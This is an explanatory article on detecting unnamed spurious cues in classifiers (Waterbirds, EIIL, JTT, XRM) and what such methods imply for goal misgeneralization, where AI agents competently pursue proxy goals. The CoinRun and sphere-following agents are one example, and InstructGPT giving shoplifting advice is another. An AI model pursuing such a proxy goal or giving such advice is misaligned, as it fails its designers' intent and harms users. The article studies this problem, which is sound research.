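# Finding unknown spurious cues without labels, and what it implies for preventing goal misgeneralization

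## What does a classifier's spurious cue have in common with an AI system's wrong goal?

The examples used to train a machine learning system nearly always fit more than one rule. A program trained to tell cows from camels may learn to use the animals' shape, but it may also learn to use the grass or sand behind them, and if almost every cow in the examples stands on grass, the two rules score nearly the same. Similarly, an agent trained to collect rewards in a game may come to pursue something that merely coincided with the reward during training. Researchers in image and text classification call the first problem a spurious correlation. AI safety researchers, who worry about a capable system pursuing the wrong goal, call the second goal misgeneralization. Classification researchers have built methods that search for misleading cues nobody has identified in advance. Whether such methods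 could also expose a wrong goal that nobody has thought of depends first on how similar the two problems are.

### Birds and backgrounds

A common test case on the classification side is Waterbirds, an image collection that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built for the purpose. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). A model must say whether the bird is a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set 95 percent of each kind of bird appears where one would expect it, and 5 percent appears on the wrong background. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, print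 the full breakdown:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Each of the four cells is a *group*, a set of examples with the same label and the same background. The background is a *spurious cue*, a feature that predicts the label in training but not in every situation that matters. The bird itself is the *invariant feature*, whose relation to the label stays the same in all of those situations. A rule that used only the background would label 4,555 of the 4,795 images correctly, or 95 percent. The other 240 images, the waterbirds on land and the landbirds on water, are the only evidence in the data against this rule. They are the *exceptions*, training examples on which the spurious cue predicts the wrong label.

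*Standard training* picks the model parameters θ that minimise the average error over the n training examples,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ),

where ℓ measures how badly the model does on input xᵢ with label yᵢ. Papers call this empirical risk minimization, or ERM. Every image carries the same weight, so the 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2 percent of the total, and a model could get every one of them wrong and still score close to 99 percent. Hence the interest in *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. With standard training, the image network that Sagawa and colleagues used reached 97.3 percent average accuracy on new images (weighting the groups as in the training set) and 60.0 percent on the worst group.

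By the end of training, the network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. A network of that size can memorise 56 pictures, but doing so does little to help it classify new ones. When the researchers stopped training after a single pass through the data, average accuracy on new images was still 93.8 percent, while worst-group accuracy was 6.7 percent. They then replaced the average in the objective with the maximum over groups, so that training concentrates on whichever groups have the highest error. With the same early stop, worst-group accuracy rose to 86.0 percent and average accuracy barely changed. This method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), needs a background tag on every training image. Sagawa and colleagues had the tags because they had made the images by pasting birds onto backgrounds.

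Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use a different kind of tag. They assume that the data come sorted into *environments*, each collected under one set of conditions, and that the strength of spurious cues varies across them. In their example, green pasture appears in 80 percent of the cow pictures from one country and 90 percent of those from another. The link between grass and cows changes while the link between cow shape and cows stays the same, which reveals that grass is the spurious cue. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) therefore looks for a representation of the input for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. For a simple regression example, let X₁ be random with variance σ², let Y equal X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and let X₂ equal Y plus noise of variance 1. A predictor of Y that uses both variables gives X₂ the weight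 σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 0.91 in an environment where σ² is 10 and 0.95 where it is 20. A predictor that uses only X₁ gives it the weight 1 in both. Only the second predictor satisfies the IRM constraint, and it still works in a new environment where X₂ no longer tracks Y. The common practice of pooling and shuffling the data discards the information needed to tell the two predictors apart.

IRM does not always work as intended. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a simple setting in which it selects an invariant predictor that does worse in new environments. The more basic problem is where the tags should come from, since nobody can sort photographs by background before suspecting the background. Environment labels require less knowledge, and the name of a country or hospital on the file may be enough, but they help only if the unknown cue varies between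 those environments. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) adds that annotation is expensive, that it inherits the annotators' biases, and that the patterns that mislead a network may be invisible to people. It cites chest X-ray classifiers from the COVID-19 pandemic, which relied on the patient's age or position and seemed accurate until they were tested in a new hospital.

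### Capable, and after the wrong thing

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the agent so that it earns more. The *intended goal* is what the designers want the agent to pursue. A *proxy goal* is a different goal that earns about as much reward in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization as what happens when an agent earns little reward in a new situation because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward from the one used to train it.

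*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) widens the definition to any learning system. A model misgeneralizes its goal when, in a new situation, it has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead of the intended one. The paper counts a model as capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well. Neither definition requires the model to represent a goal explicitly or to want anything, since "goal" is shorthand for a task that the model's behaviour solves well.

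One of the agents that Shah and colleagues studied shows which failures the definition excludes. The agent must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. During training, it is often accompanied by a scripted bot that visits the spheres in the right order, and it learns to follow the bot. When the researchers swapped in a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still followed it, steering skilfully around obstacles while accumulating negative reward. This is goal misgeneralization. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is incompetence. The difference matters in practice because an agent that stands still or moves at random gets a reward of about 0 or 1, far better than the agent that competently follows the wrong bot.

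The reward was not at fault either, since the agent received it only for the right order. When the reward is faulty, a problem usually called reward misspecification or specification gaming, the unwanted behaviour scores well by the designers' own measure. In goal misgeneralization it scores badly, so applying that measure in the new situation would reveal the failure. The two problems are easy to tell apart in a game, but this can be hard elsewhere. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Perhaps the human raters had rarely seen such requests, so training did not correct the proxy goal "be informative". But the raters were also instructed to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have rewarded such answers, in which case the feedback was wrong. Shah and colleagues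 do not decide between these explanations.

Langosco and colleagues use a formal test to distinguish incompetence from the pursuit of a goal. It compares how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing a goal with how probable it would be if the agent were a "device", a fixed table of reactions with no goal. They tried the test on paths they had constructed in a small grid. It gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to paths that led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, and 0.07 to paths that mostly wandered at random. They say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so they infer their trained agents' goals from behavior instead.

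### The coin at the end of the level

Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game whose levels a program generates. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco and colleagues' only change for training was to put the coin at the far right end of every level, next to a wall. After training, the agent reliably reached the coin. When they then moved the coin to random reachable places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level.

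The training set had 100,000 levels, which varied in layout but always had the coin at the end. The training data therefore contained no exceptions, a condition called *complete correlation*, which is harder than the one in Waterbirds. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed at random in different shares of the training levels. When that share was just 2 percent, the agents missed the coin and ran to the end far less often, and the failure became rarer still as the share grew.

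Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and varied how far the coin could stray from the end. The agent that had only seen coins at the end again ran past coins in the middle. An agent trained with coins spread evenly over the last fifth of the level went for the coin wherever it was. Exceptions in this experiment were common but all close to the end, whereas those in the 2 percent experiment were rare but could lie anywhere. It is encouraging that either kind was enough, and in particular that an agent that had never seen a coin in the left half of a level still went for one there.

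Both teams tested how completely the original agent ignored the coin. An agent that runs right will sometimes bump into the coin by accident, so they compared its behavior with a case where the coin was invisible. Shah and colleagues found nearly identical rewards whether or not the agent could see the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent missed the coin less often than it would have by accident, so even this agent seems to have been somewhat drawn to the coin.

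The 2 percent figure should not be taken as a general recipe. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and saw the same failure when they moved it. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner during training, and enlarged the region step by step. Performance improved, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, long after location had stopped being a perfect guide.

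### How the two problems line up

| | Classifier on Waterbirds | Agent in CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Label: waterbird or landbird | Reward: 10 points for the coin |
| What the designers want used or pursued | Invariant feature: the bird | Intended goal: reach the coin |
| What goes along with it in training | Spurious cue: the background | Proxy goal: move right |
| Evidence that separates them | Exception: a waterbird on land | A level with the coin away from the end |
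| Knowledge that makes repair easy | Environment or group labels | Knowing the proxy goal, and so which levels to add |

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make the fourth row precise. They call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. Such a level can never produce a training signal against pursuing the proxy. In a *distinguishing* level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy is not optimal for the intended goal. In their result, total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, α is the share of distinguishing levels in training, and ε is how far the average reward is from the best possible when training stops. They prove that if α is no larger than ε, training could return a policy that pursues the proxy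 perfectly in deployment, at the expense of the intended goal. As with the 56 waterbirds, failures that are rare enough have little effect on the average.

The theorem establishes that such a policy exists, but not whether training will find it. That depends on *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learning method prefer one solution among those that fit the data equally well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) has a similarly limited lemma, which states that if the training situations are ambiguous between the training objective and a substantially different one, training *may* yield an agent that pursues the different one elsewhere. The evidence that this does happen comes from the coin and cheese experiments discussed earlier.

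Classifier failures can also be described as misgeneralized goals. Shah and colleagues do this for several well-known cases, including a skin-lesion classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, and a classifier of wolves and huskies that relied on snow. The description is fair, but the word "goal" adds little. We can call the snow detector competent at the wrong task or incompetent at the right one, and the choice makes little difference. Langosco and colleagues similarly say that the two kinds of failure are difficult to disentangle in supervised learning, that is, in learning from labelled examples. The distinction matters for an agent, because a capable agent can use its skills to bring about states that a confused one would never reach. An agent's behaviour also influences the data it receives next, unlike a bird classifier's.

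The row about labels and rewards assumes that both remain correct in the exceptions. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land is still labelled "waterbird", so the exceptions are reliable evidence. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have to assume that reward also remains correct in the rare levels where the goals diverge. They note that work on spurious correlations makes the parallel assumption, and that reward functions may well fail in these cases. If the reward does fail there, training on more exceptions would reinforce the wrong behavior, and the problem would again be one of faulty reward.

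The comparison is weakest in the last row. A hospital's name can serve as an environment label even when nobody knows what the spurious cue is. The repairs in CoinRun relied on knowledge of the cue itself, which is much stronger information. Langosco and colleagues knew to move the coin because they had fixed it in place, just as Sagawa and colleagues knew which backgrounds they had pasted.

### When nobody knows the proxy

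Outside such constructed cases, designers would have to guess what to vary. Shah and colleagues consider this the core difficulty with adding variety to the training data, and note that countless features of the world stay constant throughout any training run. Their example is a scheduling assistant trained before the pandemic, when nobody would have thought to include one in the training data. The assistant learns to book restaurant tables when it should have learned to arrange whatever meeting its user prefers.

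A proxy can be hard to identify even after the failure has been observed. The CoinRun agent might have learned to go right, or to reach the wall where the coin had always been. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right. But the same training run on this simple game had produced a different proxy in the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall.

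Knowledge of inductive bias might narrow the guesses, but the evidence so far is mixed. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, favouring colour over shape, 89 percent of the time. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek coloured shapes in small mazes and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were largely consistent with a fixed ranking of the objects, which suggests that there is a pattern to predict. But in these mazes, shape tended to matter more than colour.

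If designers cannot reliably guess the proxy, they need another way to find the exceptions. In Waterbirds, the exceptions show up as mistakes. After one pass through the data, the network of Sagawa and colleagues still misclassified 93 percent of its worst training group, while it got most of the other images right. Mistakes like these might identify the exceptions even when nobody knows what they have in common.

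## How can a model's own mistakes expose a cue nobody has named?

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 pictures of birds, half of them waterbirds and half landbirds. The background matches the bird in 950 pictures and doesn't match in the other 50, 25 of each kind. A model that uses only the background gets exactly those 50 wrong, so its mistakes identify every exception without anyone having to suspect the background. If each of the 50 counts 19 times in a second round of training, their total weight is 50 × 19 = 950, the same as that of the matching pictures. The background then no longer predicts the kind of bird, and the second model must rely on something else, such as the bird itself.

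The same list can split the data into two environments, one with the 950 matching pictures and the other with the 50 exceptions. The background then always predicts the right answer in the first environment and the wrong answer in the second, while the bird predicts the answer equally well in both.

Real models make less convenient mistakes. If the first model has memorised half of the exceptions, its list of errors holds only the other 25, and at a weight of 19 the background still predicts the correct label about two times in three. If the list holds all 50 exceptions but also 60 ordinary pictures that the model happened to get wrong, no weight can balance the data, because every increase adds more pictures that agree with the background than pictures that disagree. The approach therefore needs a *reference model*, a first model whose errors or predictions sort the training data, that gets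 most of the exceptions wrong and few of the ordinary pictures. Getting such a model is hard, and telling whether you have one without knowing the cue turned out to be harder.

### Environment inference

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs training data that is divided into environments. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) presents EIIL, a method for inferring the environments when the data come without any. It has three steps.

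The reference model comes from standard training. On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues got better results when they trained it only partly, and they suspect this is because networks learn easy features, such as background colour, early.

Next, they freeze the reference model and search for the division of the data that violates invariance most. IRM requires that the same classifier be optimal in every environment. A practical way to check this is to multiply the model's output by a number w, set to 1, and see whether changing w would lower the error in a given environment. If it would, the model is not optimal there. IRM adjusts the model until the derivative with respect to w is small everywhere. EIIL leaves the model Φ alone and adjusts the environments until the derivative is large. Each example i gets a probability qᵢ(e) of belonging to environment e, and the search chooses these probabilities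 to maximise

‖∇_w R̃ᵉ‖, where R̃ᵉ = (1/N) Σ qᵢ(e) ℓ(w·Φ(xᵢ), yᵢ).

In the example of the 1,000 pictures, a model that reads only the background, and has learned that it is right 95 percent of the time, gives each picture a score of +2.94 or −2.94 (2.94 is the logarithm of the odds, 19 to 1). As w increases, the error changes with a slope of −0.147 for each picture where the background is right and +2.80 for each exception. Over the whole set these slopes cancel, since 950 × 0.147 and 50 × 2.80 both come to about 140, because standard training has already found the best w for the pooled data. Any environment that mixes the two kinds of picture keeps some of this cancellation, so the derivative is largest when they are completely separated. The search therefore ends with the 950 in one environment and the 50 in the other, without any background labels.

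Finally, a new model trains from scratch on the inferred environments, using IRM, group DRO or any other method that needs environments.

Creager and colleagues state the principle as Proposition 1, for binary features and labels and two environments. Invariance means that a given model output goes with the same average label in both environments. If the environments differ in how often the spurious cue agrees with the label, a reference model that uses only the cue violates invariance as much as any model can. Conversely, for such a model, the division that violates invariance most puts the examples where cue and label agree in one environment and those where they disagree in the other. For example, when the model outputs "water", every picture in one environment shows a waterbird and none in the other does, which is the largest possible difference.

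The proposition requires the reference model to ignore the invariant feature entirely. Creager and colleagues say that guaranteeing this would require already knowing the cue or having a model that extracts it. The proposition does not cover a reference model that uses both the bird and the background, though such a model may still produce useful environments.

On Waterbirds, the mixture was good enough for group DRO to raise worst-group accuracy from 60.3 percent under standard training to 78.7 percent, while average accuracy fell only from 97.3 to 96.9 percent. Group DRO with the true group labels reached 84.6 percent on the worst group. But EIIL's gain falls from about 18 points to about 6 against a better baseline. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports 72.6 percent for standard training on the same benchmark, with settings chosen for worst-group accuracy.

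### When the reference model is right for the right reason

A test on coloured digits shows how much EIIL depends on its reference model. The task is to tell handwritten digits from 0 to 4 apart from digits from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that classifies perfectly by shape can score at most 75 percent. Colour agrees with the label in 80 percent of one training environment and 90 percent of another, but in only 10 percent of the test set. A model trained in the standard way relies on colour and scores 13.8 percent on the test set. IRM, given the two environments, reaches 65.5 percent. EIIL, which gets only the pooled data, reaches 68.4 percent. The environments it infers are better than the original ones because the agreement between colour and label differs far more between them.

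Creager and colleagues then varied the share of wrong labels. This changes how well shape predicts the label, while colour's accuracy stays at 85 percent on average. With more than 20 percent of the labels wrong, EIIL matched or beat IRM. Between 10 and 20 percent, it did worse than IRM but better than standard training. Below 10 percent, shape is the better predictor, standard training learns to use shape, and EIIL fails.

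A reference model that relies on shape makes its mistakes on the pictures with wrong labels. When EIIL sorts the data by those mistakes, the relation between shape and label differs between environments, so the final model learns to avoid shape. EIIL therefore does harm when the reference model already relied on the right feature. When Creager and colleagues used a hand-built reference model that relied only on colour, EIIL did well at every level of noise, so the problem lies in the reference model and not in the later steps.

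Whether a network adopts a cue depends partly on how well the cue predicts the label and partly on how easy it is to learn. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, coloured handwritten digits so that in 99 percent of the training pictures each digit had its own typical colour. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3 percent on test pictures where colour and digit were unrelated, against 96.4 percent for a network with unbiased training data. When the network instead had to name the colour, with the digit as the misleading cue, it scored 99.97 percent, against 100 percent with unbiased training data. The correlation was equally strong in both cases, but colour is easier to learn than shape.

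Nam and colleagues also tracked errors during training. Where the cue did harm, the error on pictures that fitted the cue quickly fell to near zero. The error on the exceptions rose at first and began to fall only after the network had learned the rest. A network early in training is therefore closer to the ideal reference model than a fully trained one.

### Reweighting the mistakes

Two simpler methods skip the search for environments and use the mistakes directly as weights. Nam and colleagues' own method, Learning from Failure (LfF), trains two networks side by side, one deliberately biased and one meant to escape the bias. The biased network minimises (1 − pᵠ)/q in place of the usual loss, where p is the probability it assigns to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The effect is to multiply each example's usual influence on the network by pᵠ. Examples that the network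 already gets right count for more, those it gets wrong count for less, and its early preference hardens. The other network gives each example the weight

L_B / (L_B + L_D),

where L_B and L_D are the current losses of the biased and the debiased network on that example. An exception with losses of 3 and 1 gets a weight of 0.75, while an ordinary picture with losses of 0.05 and 0.45 gets 0.1.

On the coloured digits, LfF raised accuracy from 50.3 to 74.0 percent. When Nam and colleagues replaced the deliberately biased network with an ordinary one, accuracy was 49.9 percent, no better than without LfF. An ordinary network learns something about the digits as well as the colours, so its mistakes no longer reliably identified the images with misleading colours.

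Just Train Twice (JTT), the method of Liu and colleagues, is the 1,000-picture example put into practice. They run standard training for a limited number of passes through the data, list every training example that the model misclassifies, and then train a new model on a dataset in which each listed example appears many times. They tried it on Waterbirds and on three other benchmarks that recur in this literature:

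- In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the model must say whether a person is blond. The spurious cue is gender, and blond men make up 0.9 percent of the training set.
- In MultiNLI the model must say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "no" or "never", which serve as the cue.
- In CivilComments the model must say whether an online comment is toxic, and the cue is the mention of a demographic group.

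JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6 to 86.7 percent on Waterbirds, from 47.2 to 81.1 percent on CelebA, from 67.9 to 72.6 percent on MultiNLI, and from 57.4 to 69.3 percent on CivilComments.

The lists behind these results are much messier than the ideal one. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues' figures imply a list of roughly 260 pictures. It has 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but only about 70 of the 184 landbirds on water. More than half of the list is waterbirds on water, which are not exceptions. Liu and colleagues think the model misclassifies these because waterbirds are rare in the data. The pictures are still useful, since worst-group accuracy falls to 80.7 percent without them on the list. If each picture on such a list counts 50 times, the share of waterbirds rises from 1.6 to about 40 percent among pictures with land backgrounds and falls from 85 to about 68 percent among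 those with water backgrounds, so the background still carries some information about the bird, but far less than before.

The individual pictures on the list hardly matter. When Liu and colleagues replaced each one with a random picture from the same group, worst-group accuracy was 86 percent. But accuracy dropped to 77.1 percent when they redrew the list every ten passes from the second model's current mistakes, so keeping the list fixed does matter.

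### Somebody had named the cue after all

JTT's user must choose its settings, most importantly how long to train the first model. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 passes work well, and the list of mistakes is less informative with fewer or more. Liu and colleagues tried many combinations of settings and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a *validation set*, examples held back from training for this purpose. To compute that accuracy, they needed to know the background of every picture in the set. They point out that a practitioner must therefore know about the spurious correlation beforehand.

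Much of the benefit came from choosing settings with a group-labelled validation set. In Pezeshki and colleagues' comparison, JTT's worst-group accuracy falls without one from 86.7 to 71.2 percent on Waterbirds and from 81.1 to 48.3 percent on CelebA. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy, JTT reached only 62.5 and 40.6 percent, and LfF only 44.1 and 24.4 percent. Exceptions are too rare to affect the average, which is also why standard training fails. Average accuracy therefore favours longer training and looser constraints on the model, and both make the list of mistakes less useful.

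EIIL also performs about the same as standard training when there are no group labels for validation. *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (Bao and Barzilay, 2022) reports that EIIL got 64.5 percent on Waterbirds and 41.7 percent on CelebA in this setting, compared with 64.8 and 41.1 percent for standard training.

Nobody can label a validation set for a proxy goal that nobody has thought of. When the cue is known, a small labelled set can be enough. On Waterbirds, JTT did as well with 119 labelled validation pictures as with all 1,199, though its worst-group accuracy fell to 76.0 percent with about 60. But anyone who has such labels can use them more directly. Bao and Barzilay trained a model to recognise the cue on the labelled validation set, used it to label the training set, and ran group DRO on the resulting groups. This simple baseline beat EIIL, JTT and LfF on Waterbirds,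 CelebA and MultiNLI.

A more promising approach is to choose settings using a measure that needs only ordinary labels. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets, and found that choosing by accuracy on the worst class, for example waterbirds as a whole, worked surprisingly well. Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, stop training when the classes' accuracies are closest together. With this rule, JTT keeps a worst-group accuracy of 87.1 percent on Waterbirds and 75.4 percent on CelebA, so how much accuracy it loses without group labels depends heavily on the measure used instead.

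Li and colleagues prove that if all groups have similar accuracy, so do the classes. The converse is false, and the 1,000 pictures are a counterexample. The model that uses only the background scores 95 percent on both waterbirds and landbirds, so worst-class accuracy is high and the gap between classes is zero, yet it gets every exception wrong. Li and colleagues also found that a small gap between classes went with high worst-group accuracy in every setting they tried, including when they varied class and group sizes. That is useful evidence about benchmarks of this type, but relying on it for an unknown cue means assuming that the new case resembles those benchmarks.

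### Splitting and twins

Bao and Barzilay's main method needs no group labels at any stage. One model, the splitter, divides the data into a training part and a test part. Another, the predictor, learns from the training part and is tested on the other. The splitter then learns to move examples that the predictor got right out of the test part, and the cycle repeats until the test part is as hard as possible. To rule out trivial solutions, about three quarters of the data must stay in the training part, and both parts must have a similar mix of labels. Group DRO on the final split reached 86.1 percent on Waterbirds and 83.3 percent on CelebA. The method is slow, though. A single run on Waterbirds took Pezeshki and colleagues about 20 hours, and they found that worst-group accuracy varied by up to 7 points either way depending on two of the method's settings.

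Their own method, cross-risk minimization (XRM), takes ten minutes on the same hardware. It trains two networks, the twins, each on a random half of the training data, so every picture is new to one of them. This removes an ambiguity in JTT, where a picture may be missing from JTT's list of mistakes only because the model memorised it.

XRM also changes labels as it goes. At each step, the twin that has not trained on a picture predicts its label, and with a certain probability this prediction replaces the label in the training data. If p is the twin's confidence and n the number of classes, the probability is

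(p − 1/n) · n/(n − 1).

With two classes this is 2p − 1, which is 0 for a pure guess and 0.8 when the twin is 90 percent confident. Suppose a picture of a waterbird on land belongs to one twin's half, and the other twin relies on the background and classifies it as a landbird with 90 percent confidence. The picture will probably be relabeled "landbird" in the training data, so it will no longer count as evidence against the background rule. The twin that trains on it then relies more on the background, which makes its predictions for the other half more biased. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an "echo chamber" and create it intentionally, because they want twins that get every exception wrong.

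After training the twins, Pezeshki and colleagues go back to the original labels. They put each picture that at least one twin misclassifies into one environment and the rest into the other. They sort the validation set the same way, so they can choose the final model's settings by a worst-group accuracy computed without human group labels. To choose the twins' settings, they try ten combinations and keep the one with the most changed labels at the end of training. They reason that every changed label marks a confident mistake on an unseen picture, and so a probable exception. On Waterbirds, the share of changed labels rose and fell with the final model's worst-group accuracy.

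The table gives the worst-group accuracies, in percent, that Pezeshki and colleagues list for the four benchmarks. BAM, the method of Li and colleagues, gives every training example its own adjustable term, which can absorb the error on that example so that the network never has to learn the hard ones. BAM then removes these terms, lists the examples the network gets wrong, and continues training the same network with each listed example repeated many times. JTT starts again with a new model instead.

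| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, no group labels | 70.4 | 63.3 | 70.7 | 66.7 | 67.8 |
| JTT, no group labels | 71.2 | 48.3 | 65.1 | 51.0 | 58.9 |
| BAM, no group labels | 89.1 | 80.1 | 70.8 | 79.3 | 79.8 |
| XRM with group DRO, no group labels | 86.1 | 88.5 | 72.8 | 70.1 | 79.4 |
| Group DRO with human group labels | 88.0 | 88.7 | 75.3 | 73.7 | 81.4 |

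XRM recovers about 85 percent of the difference between standard training without group labels and group DRO with them, a strong result for a method that uses only inputs and labels. BAM's mean is slightly higher, but only because of CivilComments, where it beats group DRO with human labels by more than 5 points. Li and colleagues' CivilComments figures are probably not comparable with the others, because their rerun of JTT on that dataset also scored far higher than the original paper reported (77.7 percent against 69.3). On the other three benchmarks, XRM averages 82.5 percent and BAM 80.0.

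### From a list of mistakes to a name

None of these methods identifies the cue itself, so a person has to look at the examples. Pezeshki and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs without group labels, and the twins' mistakes led them to an unannotated cue, background colour. The planes that the twins classified correctly were mostly set against blue sky, and the correctly classified deer stood on green landscapes. The misclassified planes and deer had less typical surroundings.

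The division XRM finds does not always reveal a cue that people can name. In another experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues pooled paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of subject and let XRM divide them. For houses, the division partly followed the style of the picture. For dogs it had nothing to do with style, and they do not identify what it did follow. The environments were still useful. Accuracy on the worst test style was 77.3 percent with XRM's environments, 77.7 percent with the human style labels and 71.6 percent with a random division. They say this is fine for a classifier, since the aim is to weaken the cue, not to describe it. It is less useful to someone who wants to know which goal an agent has learned.

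A model can also get a picture wrong because the picture is mislabelled. Bao and Barzilay warn that their splitter may collect mislabelled examples in the test part, and that a final model trained to do well on them will memorise the errors. Pezeshki and colleagues mention an earlier method, CrossSplit, which also trains two networks on separate halves of the data but treats a confident mistake on an unseen example as a sign of a wrong label. A confident mistake can therefore be a reason to give an example more weight or to correct its label.

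Methods that work without group labels still depend on human judgement. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that LfF relies on a person to say whether the cue is easier to learn than the intended feature, which they call "a yes/no type of knowledge". XRM relies on the same judgement, and it did worse than standard training when Pezeshki and colleagues made the easy feature the intended one.

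## Why can training data alone not say which cue is the intended one?

Training data cannot confirm that the easy feature is the spurious one. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show why with an example small enough to work out by hand. Each example has two features and a label, all of which are either 0 or 1. We can think of the features as the shape and the colour of a handwritten digit. Shape matches the label in 75 percent of the examples, and colour matches it in 85 percent. Whether one matches has no bearing on whether the other does, so the share of each combination is a simple product:

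| | Colour matches the label | Colour does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Shape matches the label | 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 | 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125 |
| Shape does not match | 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125 | 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375 |

These four numbers are everything that inputs and labels can reveal here. A larger data set would only measure them more precisely.

### Two stories behind one table

Lin and colleagues describe two ways in which such data could arise. In the first, shape is the invariant feature. A coin toss picks the shape, and the label copies it 75 percent of the time. The colour then copies the label, 80 percent of the time in one environment and 90 percent in the other. In the second, colour is the invariant feature. A coin toss picks the colour, and the label copies it 85 percent of the time. The shape then copies the label, 80 percent of the time in one environment and 70 percent in the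 other. Half the data comes from each environment.

| | Both match | Only shape | Only colour | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape intended, environment 1 | 0.600 | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
| Shape intended, environment 2 | 0.675 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| Average | 0.6375 | 0.1125 | 0.2125 | 0.0375 |
| Colour intended, environment 1 | 0.680 | 0.120 | 0.170 | 0.030 |
| Colour intended, environment 2 | 0.595 | 0.105 | 0.255 | 0.045 |
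| Average | 0.6375 | 0.1125 | 0.2125 | 0.0375 |

If we know which environment each example came from, we can tell the two explanations apart, because only the invariant feature matches the label equally often in both environments. If we pool the examples without recording their environments, both explanations give the same table.

The choice between the two cues matters a great deal in a new environment where the spurious cue matches the label only 10 percent of the time. If colour is the spurious cue, a model that uses colour scores 10 percent and a model that uses shape scores 75 percent. If shape is the spurious cue, the colour model scores 85 percent and the shape model scores 10 percent.

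Inferring the environments from the data does not solve this problem, because the same table can be divided in two ways. If we separate the examples where colour matches the label from those where it does not, shape matches the label in 75 percent of both parts (0.6375 / 0.85 and 0.1125 / 0.15), so shape looks invariant. If we separate them by whether shape matches the label, colour matches it in 85 percent of both parts, so colour looks invariant. EIIL chooses between these divisions based on what its reference model has learned, and that model is trained on the same data whichever cue is intended.

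### Every data set has a rival story

Lin and colleagues prove that the example generalizes. They count a feature as invariant if it is a direct cause of the label. For any data that mixes several environments and has some invariant and some spurious features, there is another process that produces exactly the same distribution of inputs and labels, but in which at least one of the originally spurious features is invariant.

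The proof works because a joint distribution contains no record of the order in which its parts came about. For shape s, colour c and label y,

P(s) · P(y | s) · P(c | y, s) = P(c) · P(y | c) · P(s | y, c).

The left side describes a process that picks the shape first, then the label, then the colour. The right side starts with the colour. To turn it into a working process, we draw a colour and then a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.85, we set the label to match the colour, and otherwise we give it the other value. We then use a second random number to pick the shape, with the probabilities from the original data for that label and colour. The resulting data have the same distribution as the original, but colour now causes the label and shape is a by-product. If there are several invariant features, the proof swaps only one of them with the spurious ones.

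The Waterbirds training data also has two possible explanations. In the usual one, the label records the type of bird, and the 240 exceptions are birds in unusual places. In the other, the label is meant to record the habitat, 240 of the labels are wrong, and someone pasted a bird into each picture to match its label. Nobody would believe the second explanation, because everybody knows what "waterbird" means, but that knowledge comes from outside the 4,795 pairs of picture and label.

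### Making colour the intended feature

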